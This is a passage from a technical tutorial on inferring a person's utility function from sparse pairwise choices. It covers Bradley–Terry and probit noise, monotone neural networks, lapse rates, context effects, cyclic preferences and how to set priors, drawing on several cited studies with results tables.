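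To learn from comparisons, a Siamese network scores the two options separately with the same weights, and only the difference between the scores enters the Bradley–Terry formula. Swapping A and B changes the sign of the difference, so the probabilities for the two directions always add up to 1. The implied choices are also transitive. If A has a higher utility than B, and B a higher one than C, the predicted probability of choosing A over C is above one half, and it is higher than the probability of choosing A over B or B over C. The network has these properties even before training. Because of the shift ambiguity, the constant in the output unit has no effect on the predictions.

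Training raises the utility of the chosen option and lowers that of the rejected one. If the model gave the choice a probability of p, the size of the adjustment is proportional to 1 − p. Other things being equal, a choice predicted at 99% produces an adjustment one fiftieth as large as a choice predicted at 50%.

In *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) put a prior and an approximate posterior on the weights of such a network and call it a preferential Bayesian neural network. It has hidden layers of 100 and 10 units. They tested it on three datasets that give a numerical value for each item, such as house prices in Boston, and simulated a person who always picks the item with the higher value. They selected questions separately for the network and for a Gaussian process, using information gain for both.

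| Dataset | Features | Network weights | Gaussian process, 50 answers | Network, 50 answers | Gaussian process, 100 answers | Network, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine CPU | 6 | 1,721 | 67% | 81% | 69% | 84% |
| Boston Housing | 13 | 2,421 | 67% | 83% | 69% | 86% |
| Pyrimidine | 27 | 3,821 | 71% | 80% | 79% | 87% |

A network with more than thirty weights per answer can still predict new choices well. But the answers came from a simulated person who, unlike real people, never made a mistake. On two of the datasets, the Gaussian process hardly improved between 50 and 100 answers, perhaps because its kernel suited the data badly. Huang and colleagues also did not try a linear model, so we can't tell from their results whether the network did well because it was flexible. A utility network should be compared with a linear function on the same held-out answers.

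The network was also about twenty times faster, taking 40 to 57 seconds for 50 questions compared with 15 minutes or more. But *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) reports the reverse. Fitting a Gaussian process to 10 or 20 comparisons took under half a second, and fitting eight small networks took 3.5 to 5.6 seconds. With so few answers, the software and the method of choosing questions probably affect the running time more than the Gaussian process's cubic scaling does.

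### A small head on a pretrained model

Texts and pictures don't come with a short list of features, so a researcher can pass each option through a frozen pretrained model and train only a small head that turns the model's outputs into a utility. If φ(x) is the vector of outputs for option x, the simplest head is u(x) = β·φ(x), a linear utility function of features learned by the pretrained model.

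The pretrained model has learned from far more data than one person could supply, so it may already represent texts of similar tone or content in similar ways. The sixty answers then only have to show which differences in tone or content the person cares about. This assumes that the model's outputs record those differences. If a model trained to recognise objects in photographs discards information about a picture's mood, no head trained on its outputs can recover it.

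A linear head that takes 4,096 outputs from the frozen layers has almost as many weights as the flat-scoring network, and it can normally fit any sixty answers perfectly, even random ones. It therefore needs a prior that keeps the weights small, or a step that reduces the outputs to a few dozen numbers before fitting. Pukdee and colleagues used 10,000 pairs to fit linear utilities to a language model's representations. Freezing the layers does make the posterior easier to compute, since only the head's weights are uncertain.

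Huang and colleagues use a related design in which two heads share hidden layers, but these layers continue to train. One head predicts an expert's preferences and the other predicts the results of expensive experiments, so the expert's answers help shape the features that both use. In a trial, eight students studied plots of three mathematical functions for two minutes each. They then answered 25 questions per function from memory about which of two points had the higher value. About 73% of their answers were correct, and the answers still sped up the search for the functions' lowest points.

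### Networks that take both options at once

A network could instead take the two descriptions as one input and return the probability that the person chooses the first option. Benavoli notes that this is the predominant approach in machine learning, because it turns the problem into ordinary classification.

A network that takes two options together and predicts which one the person prefers gives no utility for a single option. It may also put the chance of A over B at 70% and, with the inputs swapped, the chance of B over A at 60%. Averaging over the two input orders fixes this, but the network can still favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Benavoli warns that learning transitivity this way takes a substantial amount of data. When answers are sparse, a researcher who believes that the person has a utility function should build that belief into the model.

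Jerzak and colleagues describe a compromise for conjoint surveys. They keep the shared network and add an interaction term, so that the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

u(A) − u(B) + ω[b(A, B) − b(B, A)], where b(A, B) = φ(A)ᵀMφ(B)

Here φ(A) is a list of numbers that the network computes from profile A, and the matrix M and the factor ω are learned. Swapping the profiles reverses the expression's sign, so the probabilities of the two possible choices still sum to 1. But the appeal of a profile can now depend on the profile it is compared with. Suppose three profiles A, B and C have equal utilities and φ places them evenly around a circle of radius 1. With ω = 1 and a suitable M, the expression equals 0.87 for each profile against the next one around the circle. The model then predicts A over B, B over C and C over A with a probability of 70% each, as in a noisy game of rock-paper-scissors.

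This flexibility adds many parameters. In their software φ has 64 numbers, which leaves 2,016 entries of M to learn even after discarding the part that cancels out. Setting ω to zero recovers the plain shared network, which is the better starting point for sixty answers from one person. The extra term is worth considering if the answers contain cycles too regular to be mistakes.

### Monotone networks

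Researchers often know the direction of a preference before they ask for any comparisons. All else equal, almost nobody wants a higher rent or a longer commute, but an ordinary network might infer from a few odd answers that someone does. A monotone network rules this out. The researcher reverses the sign of features such as rent, so that a higher value is always better, and then uses a network whose output can't fall when a feature rises.

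One way to make the utility rise with each input is to penalise the network during training wherever the utility falls as an input rises. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) notes that this usually enforces the rule only around the training examples. The alternative is to build the rule into the network by writing each weight as exp(v), where v can be any number, so that the weight is always positive. A sum with positive weights rises when any of its inputs rises. If the function applied to the sum is also increasing, the same holds through every layer up to the utility.

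The starting values of v need some care because if v starts near zero, every weight starts near 1, and a unit with 100 inputs adds them with almost no scaling. Wang and colleagues therefore let v start as low as about −6, which gives a weight of 0.0025.

Sill (1997) proved in *Monotonic Networks* that a monotone network can approximate any continuous, bounded, increasing function with bounded slopes and inputs between 0 and 1, to any desired accuracy across the whole input range. This covers any increasing function a researcher is likely to want. The proof applies to a network that takes maxima and minima over groups of linear functions with weights of a fixed sign, and it doesn't extend to every network with positive weights.

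The most popular nonlinear function in neural networks is ReLU, which returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Sartor and colleagues explain that a ReLU network with positive weights can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as a feature rises. This is a bad restriction for utilities, because each extra square metre would have to be worth at least as much as the one before, which rules out the far more common case of diminishing returns.

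Two simple designs avoid this problem. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of positive weights can match any increasing function at any finite set of points if the activation functions alternate, from one layer to the next, between levelling off for low inputs and levelling off for high inputs. A four-layer ReLU network also works if all its weights are negative, because each layer reverses the direction and four reversals leave the output increasing in the inputs.

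### How much monotonicity helps

Wang and colleagues tested monotone networks on six design problems, including one on vehicle safety, using simulated decision makers who compared designs by their measured performance. They used an ensemble of eight networks with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units, all trained on the same answers but from different starting weights. They chose an ensemble after Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from the posterior, fitted poorly with few comparisons. They used the hinge loss instead of the Bradley–Terry probability, so a comparison stops affecting the weights once the chosen option's utility exceeds the other's by a set margin.

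Each run began with 10 or 20 comparisons, and each later round added one comparison and one new design. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the best design found and the best possible one, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The monotone ensemble beat the Gaussian process on all six problems. It also beat a linear model with positive weights on every problem except the one where the true utility was linear, where the linear model did slightly better.

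They then removed one component at a time. The results got worse without the monotonicity constraint, and also with a single network instead of eight. The unconstrained ensemble still beat the Gaussian process. Depth mattered less, since no depth from two to four layers was best throughout.

The monotone ensemble was also more accurate on new pairs after the initial 10 or 20 comparisons. It predicted 86–96% of preferences correctly, depending on the problem, compared with 82–92% for the Gaussian process. These figures seem to be based on about 50 test pairs per problem, so the smallest difference between the models, two percentage points, amounts to a single pair.

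The experiments suit the monotonicity constraint, since every simulated decision maker preferred more of everything. The Gaussian process also used a different rule for choosing questions, so the form of the model may not account for the whole difference between it and the network. The ablation is better evidence that the constraint helps when preferences are monotonic.

Wang and colleagues' networks are not strictly monotone, however, because they use the Swish function, x/(1 + exp(−x)), which decreases slightly until x reaches −1.28 and then increases. Utility can therefore decline slightly even with positive weights. With positive weights, an increasing function such as the sigmoid does guarantee monotonicity, and in their tests it performed almost as well.

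Leaky ReLU, which keeps a gentle slope for negative inputs, couldn't reproduce a utility function with two peaks along a line on which one objective improves as the other worsens. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shallowness of the network, but Sartor and colleagues' result suggests that more layers would not have helped, because leaky ReLU is convex and a convex function can't have a peak partway along a line.

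Monotonicity is a prior assumption, and it is wrong for some features. A person may want a bigger flat only up to the size they are willing to clean. The researcher can pass such features through an ordinary network and feed its outputs into the constrained layers alongside rent and commuting time. The utility then always falls with rent but can rise and fall with floor area.

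## Modelling inconsistent human answers

People sometimes give different answers to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens when people choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had five features, such as the years of life they stood to gain and the time they had already waited. The 82 participants, recruited online, saw six of the pairs twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the patients and features in varying order. They gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

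This is roughly the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with errors becoming rarer as the utility gap widens. At a precision of 1, frequencies of 99% and 86% correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 1.8. The second gap is probably too large, because even someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would give their more frequent answer 59% of the time on average. But no network, however flexible, can predict much more than 86% of the answers to pairs like the controversial ones.

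### Logistic or normal noise

The logistic noise in the Bradley–Terry model has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.8. Setting the choice precision to 1.8 therefore gives this noise the same standard deviation as the unit normal noise of the probit model, and the two models' predicted probabilities then never differ by more than 2.3 percentage points. At a precision of 1.7, they differ by less than one point. Telling such similar curves apart would take thousands of answers, so with sixty answers the researcher can use whichever model is more convenient. The conversion factor still matters when comparing fits from the two models, because the same preferences produce smaller utilities under the probit model.

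Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, derive from three axioms what the two models have in common, which is that the probability of choosing one option over another is an increasing function of the difference between their utilities. The first axiom is that the order of presentation doesn't affect the choice. The second is that the probability of choosing A over C is a continuous function of the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. The third is that for any option A and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, there is some option B such that the person would choose A over B with probability p. These axioms don't determine the shape of the curve. Deriving the logistic curve requires the further assumption that adding more options never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing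 A and B.

### Lapses

People also press the wrong button or answer without reading. Bradley–Terry treats such slips as almost impossible when the utility gap is wide, so a single one can distort the fit. A lapse rate ε allows for them by assuming that the person guesses on a fixed share of the questions:

P(A over B) = (1 − ε)/(1 + exp(−d)) + ε/2

Suppose one candidate utility function gives flat A a utility 8 higher than flat B's, another gives the two flats equal utilities, and the person picks B. With a lapse rate of zero, this answer favours the second candidate by about 1,500 to 1. With a lapse rate of 2%, the ratio falls to 48 to 1, which a few later answers could outweigh.

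Participants gave an unusual answer to the easy kidney pairs at most 1% of the time. Since a guess produces the usual answer half the time, this suggests that 2% is a reasonable upper limit on how often attentive people guess. The limit may not hold for less attentive people, because Boerstler and colleagues had already discarded the sessions in which someone failed an attention check.

*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* notes that a model without a lapse rate has to attribute guesses to the person's way of deciding, while a model with one can wrongly attribute genuine flaws in that way of deciding to lapses. As a compromise, the paper includes the lapse rate and gives it a prior. In the simulations of *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, allowing for lapses did very little harm when there were none, while ignoring real ones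 undermined the adaptive choice of questions. Active selection is vulnerable to lapses because it favours questions whose answers should be nearly free of noise. In the earlier example where half the posterior draws gave a choice a probability of 0.99 and the other half gave it 0.01, a lapse rate of 20% would reduce the information gain from 0.92 bits to 0.51.

Adding a lapse rate does not always help on real data. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* added one to a model of how people learn from rewards and found a slightly worse estimated fit to new data. But the difference was smaller than its standard error, and the model's flexible choice precision could already absorb much of the same noise. Sixty answers are too few to show whether a lapse rate helps, since at a rate of 2% they would contain about one guess. The practical choice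 is to fix the rate at 1 or 2%, or to give it a prior that keeps it small.

### Choice precision

For one person, fixing the choice precision at 1 does not restrict the model if the network can scale its utilities freely, but it does once a prior limits their size. For instance, if the prior makes utility gaps above 3 improbable, the model assigns a probability of at least about 5% to the person picking the worse option on nearly every pair. A researcher who doubts this can fit the precision along with the weights.

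The answers alone may not be enough to estimate the precision. If some setting of the weights gives every chosen option a higher utility than the rejected one, scaling up all the utility gaps makes every answer more probable, so maximum likelihood pushes the precision towards infinity. A network with thousands of weights can usually fit sixty answers perfectly, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

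Repeated questions provide more direct evidence of how consistent a person is. Someone who chooses A over B 86% of the time will contradict themselves on 24% of repeats, if the two answers are independent. Ten repeats would give only a rough estimate of the precision, but they could identify a person who is close to guessing. The repeats are best spaced out, because people who remember their first answer may give it again.

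### Ties

If the questionnaire offers "no preference" as an answer, the model needs a probability for it. One solution is to add a threshold τ, so that the person names a winner only when the noisy gap exceeds it:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(τ − d)), P(B) = 1/(1 + exp(τ + d)), P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

With τ = 1, the probability of a tie is 46% when the utilities are equal and 22% when they are 2 apart. This model is a version of ordered logit, which *Human Preference Models* presents for answers on a rating scale, along with a variant that has normal noise. Dropping the ties would be simpler, but it would discard the best evidence that two utilities are close. Forcing a choice avoids ties but takes the person some effort.

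### Why hinge loss gives no posterior

Wang and colleagues trained their monotone ensemble with hinge loss, which for a margin of 1 is max(0, 1 − d), where d is the utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. This loss can work well for predicting which option a person chooses. Cousins and colleagues trained the same model of kidney choices once with hinge loss and once with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

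Bayes' rule requires a probability for each answer, and the probabilities of the two possible answers must add up to 1 at every utility gap. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of such a probability, so exp(−loss) recovers it. With hinge loss, the values of exp(−loss) for the two answers add up to 0.74 at a gap of 0, 1.14 at a gap of 1 and 1.02 at a gap of 3. Dividing each value by the total would give valid probabilities, but training on them would no longer use hinge loss.

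A researcher can still multiply the prior by exp(−loss) and sample from the result, which statisticians call a generalised posterior. Its width depends on the weight given to the loss, and there is no choice probability to determine that weight. The spread of the samples may be a useful sign of uncertainty, but researchers should check it against new answers before treating it as a posterior probability.

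### When the choice model is wrong

No real person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove what the fit converges to in that case. With unlimited answers,

training loss = constant + average over the asked pairs of KL(p, q)

where p is the person's true choice probability for a pair, q is the model's, and KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far q is from p. Training therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often the researcher asked about it.

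How often the researcher asks about each pair can greatly affect the model's predictions. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 70%. If the researcher asks about all three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives the options equal utilities and predicts 50% for every pair. If the researcher never asks the person to compare A and C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that the person will choose A over C with a probability of 84%, when the true probability is 30%.

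Pukdee and colleagues also tested the result on simulated answers. They took choice probabilities that followed a Bradley–Terry model and shifted some of them around three-way cycles, so that each option gained in one comparison what it lost in another. They trained the same small network on answers from the original and the shifted probabilities, and measured the average error in its predicted choice probabilities.

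| Comparisons | Error when Bradley–Terry was right | Error when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

More data could not remove the extra error, because no utility function can represent a cycle. The inferred utilities were still about as accurate in both cases, because the shifts were designed to cancel out for each option and so did not change the closest Bradley–Terry model. Other departures from Bradley–Terry would change which model is closest.

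With 128 comparisons (top row), the error under the correct model was larger than the error that remained under the wrong model after 131,072. For a researcher with sixty answers, the shortage of data is therefore at least as serious a problem as cycles of this size. Cycles become a more serious problem as answers accumulate, because the posterior narrows around the closest Bradley–Terry model even if that model is wrong.

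A Bradley–Terry model can represent the choice probabilities exactly if the winning and losing options in a dataset are statistically independent of each other. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest doubting the model's fit when the preferred text is an edited version of the rejected one. This is weak evidence on its own, because a person who follows Bradley–Terry perfectly would also produce dependent winners and losers if the researcher asked only about similar options.

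### Context effects

A person's choice can depend on which other options are available. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two trips with free coffee, where 70% of people prefer Paris and 30% prefer London. Adding a third trip, to London without coffee, might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Under Bradley–Terry, adding an option can only lower the shares of the others.

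The model that De Peuter and colleagues adopt explains such reversals with a stable utility function and imperfect perception, whereas psychologists have taken them as evidence that people have no stable preferences. In the model, a person gets a noisy impression of each option's utility. They also compare the options feature by feature, judging, with occasional errors, which is higher or whether the two are about equal. They choose the option with the highest expected utility given both kinds of evidence. Adding a worse version of the London trip changes the choice because it adds comparisons that favour the original London trip.

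Calculating these choice probabilities exactly is intractable, so the team trained two neural networks to approximate them. One estimates the expected utilities from the noisy impressions, and the other predicts the choice. A combined version also borrows an idea from an existing "linear context" model, letting the average features of the available options shift the weight of each feature. The team tested the models on four sets of human choices, using linear utilities throughout. The scores are total negative log-likelihoods on held-out choices, so lower is better.

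| Dataset | Options per question | Bradley–Terry | Linear context | Rational choice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 2 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 3 | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The improvements over Bradley–Terry are modest, at 2–6%. The voting-district data are the most relevant here because they are pairwise comparisons, in which participants chose the more compact of two districts. A decoy requires a third option, but comparing options feature by feature can affect answers even when there are only two.

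On the same districts, a change in the choice model that lowered the prediction loss by only 2% produced a very different utility function. Small groups of participants had separately ranked six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues compared these rankings with the fitted utilities using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Bradley–Terry scored 0.16, the linear context model 0.29, the combined model 0.53 and the rational choice model 0.62. Some of the new models' advantage may come from the prior that the team placed on their parameters, since plain Bradley–Terry had no comparable prior.

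They also simulated a short questionnaire for each of 75 people from the property study, revealing 25 recorded answers chosen by information gain. Both new models predicted the remaining answers significantly better than the older models from the first question onwards. This is encouraging for sparse data, but the study's designers built its three-way choices to provoke context effects, so the benefit would probably be smaller for ordinary pairs of flats.

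### Heuristics

People also simplify the features they compare. In the two-stage model of Cousins and colleagues, a person first edits each feature, for example by treating the number of dependents as "none" or "some", and then adds up the edited values. A fourth axiom leads to this form by requiring that the effect of changing two features together depend only on the effects of changing each alone. A relaxed version lets the editing of one feature depend on the value of another.

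They fitted the model separately to each of 55 participants from the kidney studies. The first study had 15 participants, who gave about 383 answers each, and the second had 40, who gave about 330 each. They trained on 70% of the answers and tested on the rest. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed heuristics that people had reported using.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
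|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, Bradley–Terry loss | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Two-stage, hinge loss | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Linear | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Utility network with Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Ordinary classifier network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's answers no better than a linear model, but it described how they chose in more detail. For one participant, it showed that having any dependents mattered far more than having two instead of one, and that extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents. It predicted 78% of this person's answers, against 76% for the linear model, so the evidence for the more detailed description is slight.

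The utility network is the closest of the five to the method described here, but with about 230 training answers per person, it was 11 percentage points less accurate than a linear function in the second study. Poor training or a lack of regularisation may explain this, since a network can represent both thresholds and linear trade-offs.

Some heuristics, however, cannot be represented by any utility function. One of the simulated decision-makers picks whichever option is better on more features. Suppose flat A ranks first on rent, second on space and third on commuting time, flat B ranks second, third and first, and flat C ranks third, first and second. This decision-maker picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two features to one, and no utility function can produce such a cycle. Of the five simulated decision-makers, this was the only one for which the two-stage model failed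 to beat the baselines.

### Cyclic preferences

When a person's choices form a cycle, a researcher can split them into a part that a utility function explains and a cyclic remainder. The calculation uses the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person chooses one option over the other. Under Bradley–Terry with a precision of 1, the log-odds equal the utility gap between the two options. Utility gaps around a loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to zero. If the log-odds add up to something else, the cyclic part of each comparison is a third of that sum.

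| Comparison | Probability | Log-odds | Utility part | Cyclic part | Probability from utilities alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.82 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| B over C | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| C over A | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The three log-odds add up to 3, so the cyclic part is 1 for each pair. Subtracting it leaves log-odds that fit utilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for A, B and C. Summed over the pairs, the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, and the cyclic part accounts for 77% of the total. Fitting Bradley–Terry to equal numbers of answers about each pair gives slightly different utilities, 0.64, 0.24 and 0, because it matches how often each option wins overall rather than the log-odds.

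A single cycle in the answers proves little, because a person who finds three flats equally good will produce one a quarter of the time if the three answers are independent. Bradley–Terry predicts that, whatever the utilities, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is exactly as probable as its reverse. Someone whose answers about the same three flats repeatedly form a cycle in the same direction is therefore not just making random mistakes. Testing this requires repeated questions about all three pairs among the same three flats, and sixty answers scattered over 100 flats will include few complete sets of three pairs.

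Evidence on whether human preferences are transitive is mixed. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* examined choices about art, brands and gambles, with each of the ten pairs among five items repeated 15 times. The choices of most participants, including everyone with ventromedial frontal damage, fitted a probabilistic model of transitive preference. A commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* reanalysed the choices of each participant in that study separately. Transitive models described several of them best, but others fitted a rule that can produce cyclic preferences, in which people compare options on one feature and turn to the next only if the difference is too small to matter.

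### One utility function or several

One reason to fit a single utility function to a person's inconsistent answers is that most inconsistency looks like noise around stable preferences. De Peuter and colleagues take this view and show that even context effects are compatible with it. Another reason is that some tasks, such as recommending a flat, require a ranking, and the closest Bradley–Terry model gives a sensible one when the cyclic part of the answers is small.

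Preferences can change while the researcher is measuring them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people about pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average. Models fitted to separate sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which noise of a constant size would not cause. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. A single utility function averages the earlier and later preferences, and the person may endorse neither the average nor the earlier preferences. This is a minor concern for a ten-minute questionnaire, but it matters for a model that will still be in use next year.

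Pooling several people's answers is harder to defend, because the model then treats disagreement between people as choice noise. Suppose 60% of people prefer flat A to flat B by a utility gap of 4, and the other 40% prefer B by the same gap. About 60% of the pooled answers favour A, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of about 0.4. The fitted utility function describes a nearly indifferent person, although nobody in the group is indifferent. Pooling can also create cycles when no individual's preferences are cyclic. If a third of the group ranks the flats A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

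Researchers may want to pool answers when each person has answered only a few questions. Pooling does little harm if people differ mainly in how careful they are, since the model can use one utility function for everyone and a separate choice precision for each person. If their preferences differ, a small number of utility functions may be enough. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) shows that minimising both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices can recover the number of distinct preferences behind a set of inconsistent choices. Researchers who want to keep these options open should record who gave each answer. Otherwise, they may be unable to tell whether people disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

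## Setting the prior

When a model has few answers to learn from, its confidence comes largely from its prior. With a single comparison, we can calculate this effect exactly. Suppose the utilities of flats A and B have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The person follows the probit model, with noise of standard deviation 1 on the utility gap, and has chosen A over B once. The researcher wants the probability that the person would choose A again.

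The utility gap d has a prior variance of 2s². The person chooses A the first time if d + e₁ is positive and the second time if d + e₂ is positive, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. Each sum has a variance of 1 + 2s². Their covariance is 2s², because d appears in both, so their correlation is

r = 2s²/(1 + 2s²)

Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation r are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Dividing by 1/2, the probability of choosing A the first time, gives

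P(A again) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The same argument gives 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π for the probability that A's utility really is higher than B's.

| Prior standard deviation s | Person chooses A again | A's utility is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The person gave the same answer in every row, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the prior. The researcher can't use the answer to choose between the rows, because the first choice of A had a probability of 1/2 whatever s was.

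A flat prior doesn't avoid the problem. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) considers beta priors placed directly on the choice probability. A symmetric beta prior with parameter α works like adding α imaginary wins for each option, so after an option wins w of n comparisons, its predicted probability of winning the next one is (α + w)/(2α + n).

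| Imaginary wins for each option | After 1 win in 1 | After 9 wins in 10 | After 90 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With α = 0, all utility gaps are equally probable. Statisticians have associated this prior with total ignorance, but under it, an option that wins a pair's first comparison is certain to win the next. The four priors nearly agree after 100 comparisons of the same pair. But sixty answers about 100 flats rarely repeat a pair, so the columns after the first don't apply to most pairs.

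### What a prior on the weights implies

The usual prior for a network gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0. Training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, implicitly uses this prior. If the penalty is c/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and the program adds it to the summed Bradley–Terry loss, the best fit is the most probable setting of the weights under a normal prior with variance 1/c. Many programs average the loss over the n answers instead, which changes the prior variance to 1/(nc), so the same c gives a stricter prior as the data grow. With c = 0.01, the prior standard deviation is 1.3 for 60 answers and 0.13 for 6,000.

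Nobody has opinions about individual weights, so the researcher has to work out, layer by layer, what the prior implies for utilities. Before the activation function, the variance of a unit is the number of inputs times the variance of the weights times the mean square of an input, plus the variance of the bias. ReLU then halves the mean square. The network for flats has ten features rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, two layers of 64 ReLU units, and a standard normal prior on every weight and bias. The variance is 10 + 1 = 11 in the first layer, 64 × 5.5 + 1 = 353 in the second, and about 64 × 176.5, or 11,300, for the utility. The standard deviation is therefore about 106 for a flat's utility and about 104 for the difference in utility between two flats with uncorrelated features.

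The next table gives approximate results for this and other networks, using Bradley–Terry with a precision of 1 and standard normal priors on all the biases. The third column is the share of pairs on which the person would pick the better flat at least 95% of the time, and the last is how often they would contradict themselves if asked the same question twice.

| Network and prior on the weights | Standard deviation of utility gap | Nearly certain choices | Contradictions |
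|---|---|---|---|
| Two ReLU layers of 64, standard normal | 104 | 98% | 0.8% |
| Two ReLU layers of 256, standard normal | 415 | 99% | 0.2% |
| One ReLU layer of 64, standard normal | 21 | 89% | 4% |
| Two tanh layers of 64, standard normal | 10 | 78% | 8% |
| Two ReLU layers of 64, standard deviation 1/√inputs | 0.6 | 0% | 46% |
| The same, with the output multiplied by 9 | 5.2 | 57% | 14% |

Making both layers four times as wide makes the gaps four times as large, and adding a third ReLU layer of 64 units multiplies them by about five. The gaps are smaller with tanh because it keeps each unit between −1 and 1. Dividing each weight's standard deviation by the square root of the number of inputs to its layer stops the gaps from growing with width. This scaling is a common default, but here it implies that a person answers every question almost at random. Multiplying the output by 9 brings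 the contradictions to 14%, within the 6–20% that participants showed in the repeated kidney questions.

The activation function also affects the shape of the utility function. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its utility keeps rising or falling at a constant rate far outside the range of familiar flats, while a tanh network's utility levels off. With tanh, small first-layer weights give almost linear functions and large ones give sharp steps. As the layers widen, each utility becomes a sum of many small, independent terms, so the prior approaches a Gaussian process.

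### Setting scale and precision together

If the noise on the utility gap has standard deviation σ instead of 1, the correlation in the one-comparison example becomes 2s²/(σ² + 2s²). Only the ratio of s to σ matters, because of the scale ambiguity. A researcher who takes the prior from one paper and the choice precision from another may therefore set the level of confidence unintentionally.

With the precision fixed at 1, the researcher can express every expectation about consistency through the prior on the utility gap. The researcher can also give the precision its own prior, but then needs to check what the two priors imply together.

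A mismatch between scale and precision may explain a puzzling result from Wang and colleagues. They simulated error-free comparisons by a person with utility x₁ + 2x₂, and fitted a linear function with independent standard normal priors on its two weights. The average weights soon had the right ratio, but the ratio varied between posterior draws. The correlation between the weights, which would be 1 if every draw had the same ratio, was 0.75 after 20 comparisons, 0.85 after 40 and about 0.95 after 100. A network with the same kind of prior fitted poorly after 100 comparisons, and its last-layer weights had barely moved from the prior.

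The spread in the inferred ratio of the weights probably has more to do with the prior's scale than with the independence of the priors. Standard normal weights make very wide utility gaps improbable, so the model treats error-free answers as noisy and learns less from each one. Wang and colleagues blame independence, since comparisons determine only the relative sizes of the weights. But two independent normal weights with equal standard deviations favour no ratio over any other, because their joint density depends only on w₁² + w₂². Some of the spread is appropriate, because 20 answers leave the ratio uncertain. Maximum likelihood recovered roughly the right ratio from 20 comparisons, but a single estimate does not include a measure of that uncertainty.

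### Prior predictive checks

The table of networks above is a small prior predictive check. The full procedure uses the real options and needs no answers from the person:

1. Draw one complete setting of the weights from the prior.
2. Compute the utility of every flat on the real list.
3. Simulate answers to the planned questions, with some of them repeated.
4. Do this a thousand times and summarise the results in terms that people can judge, such as how often the person contradicts themselves or how much rent they would pay to save ten minutes of commuting.
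5. If real people would rarely behave this way, change the prior and start again.

The scale usually needs adjusting first, because it is easy to get wrong by a factor of ten. The next thing to check is the direction of the preferences. A normal prior with mean 0 gives every utility function the same probability as its negative, so in half the draws the person prefers higher rents. In a linear model, a negative prior mean for the weight on rent makes such draws less common, and a monotone network rules them out.

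The trade-offs that a prior implies are also worth checking. If two weights in a linear model have independent standard normal priors, their ratio has very heavy tails. In about 13% of draws, one of the two features matters more than ten times as much as the other. That may be reasonable for floor area and the colour of the front door, but less so for rent and commuting time.

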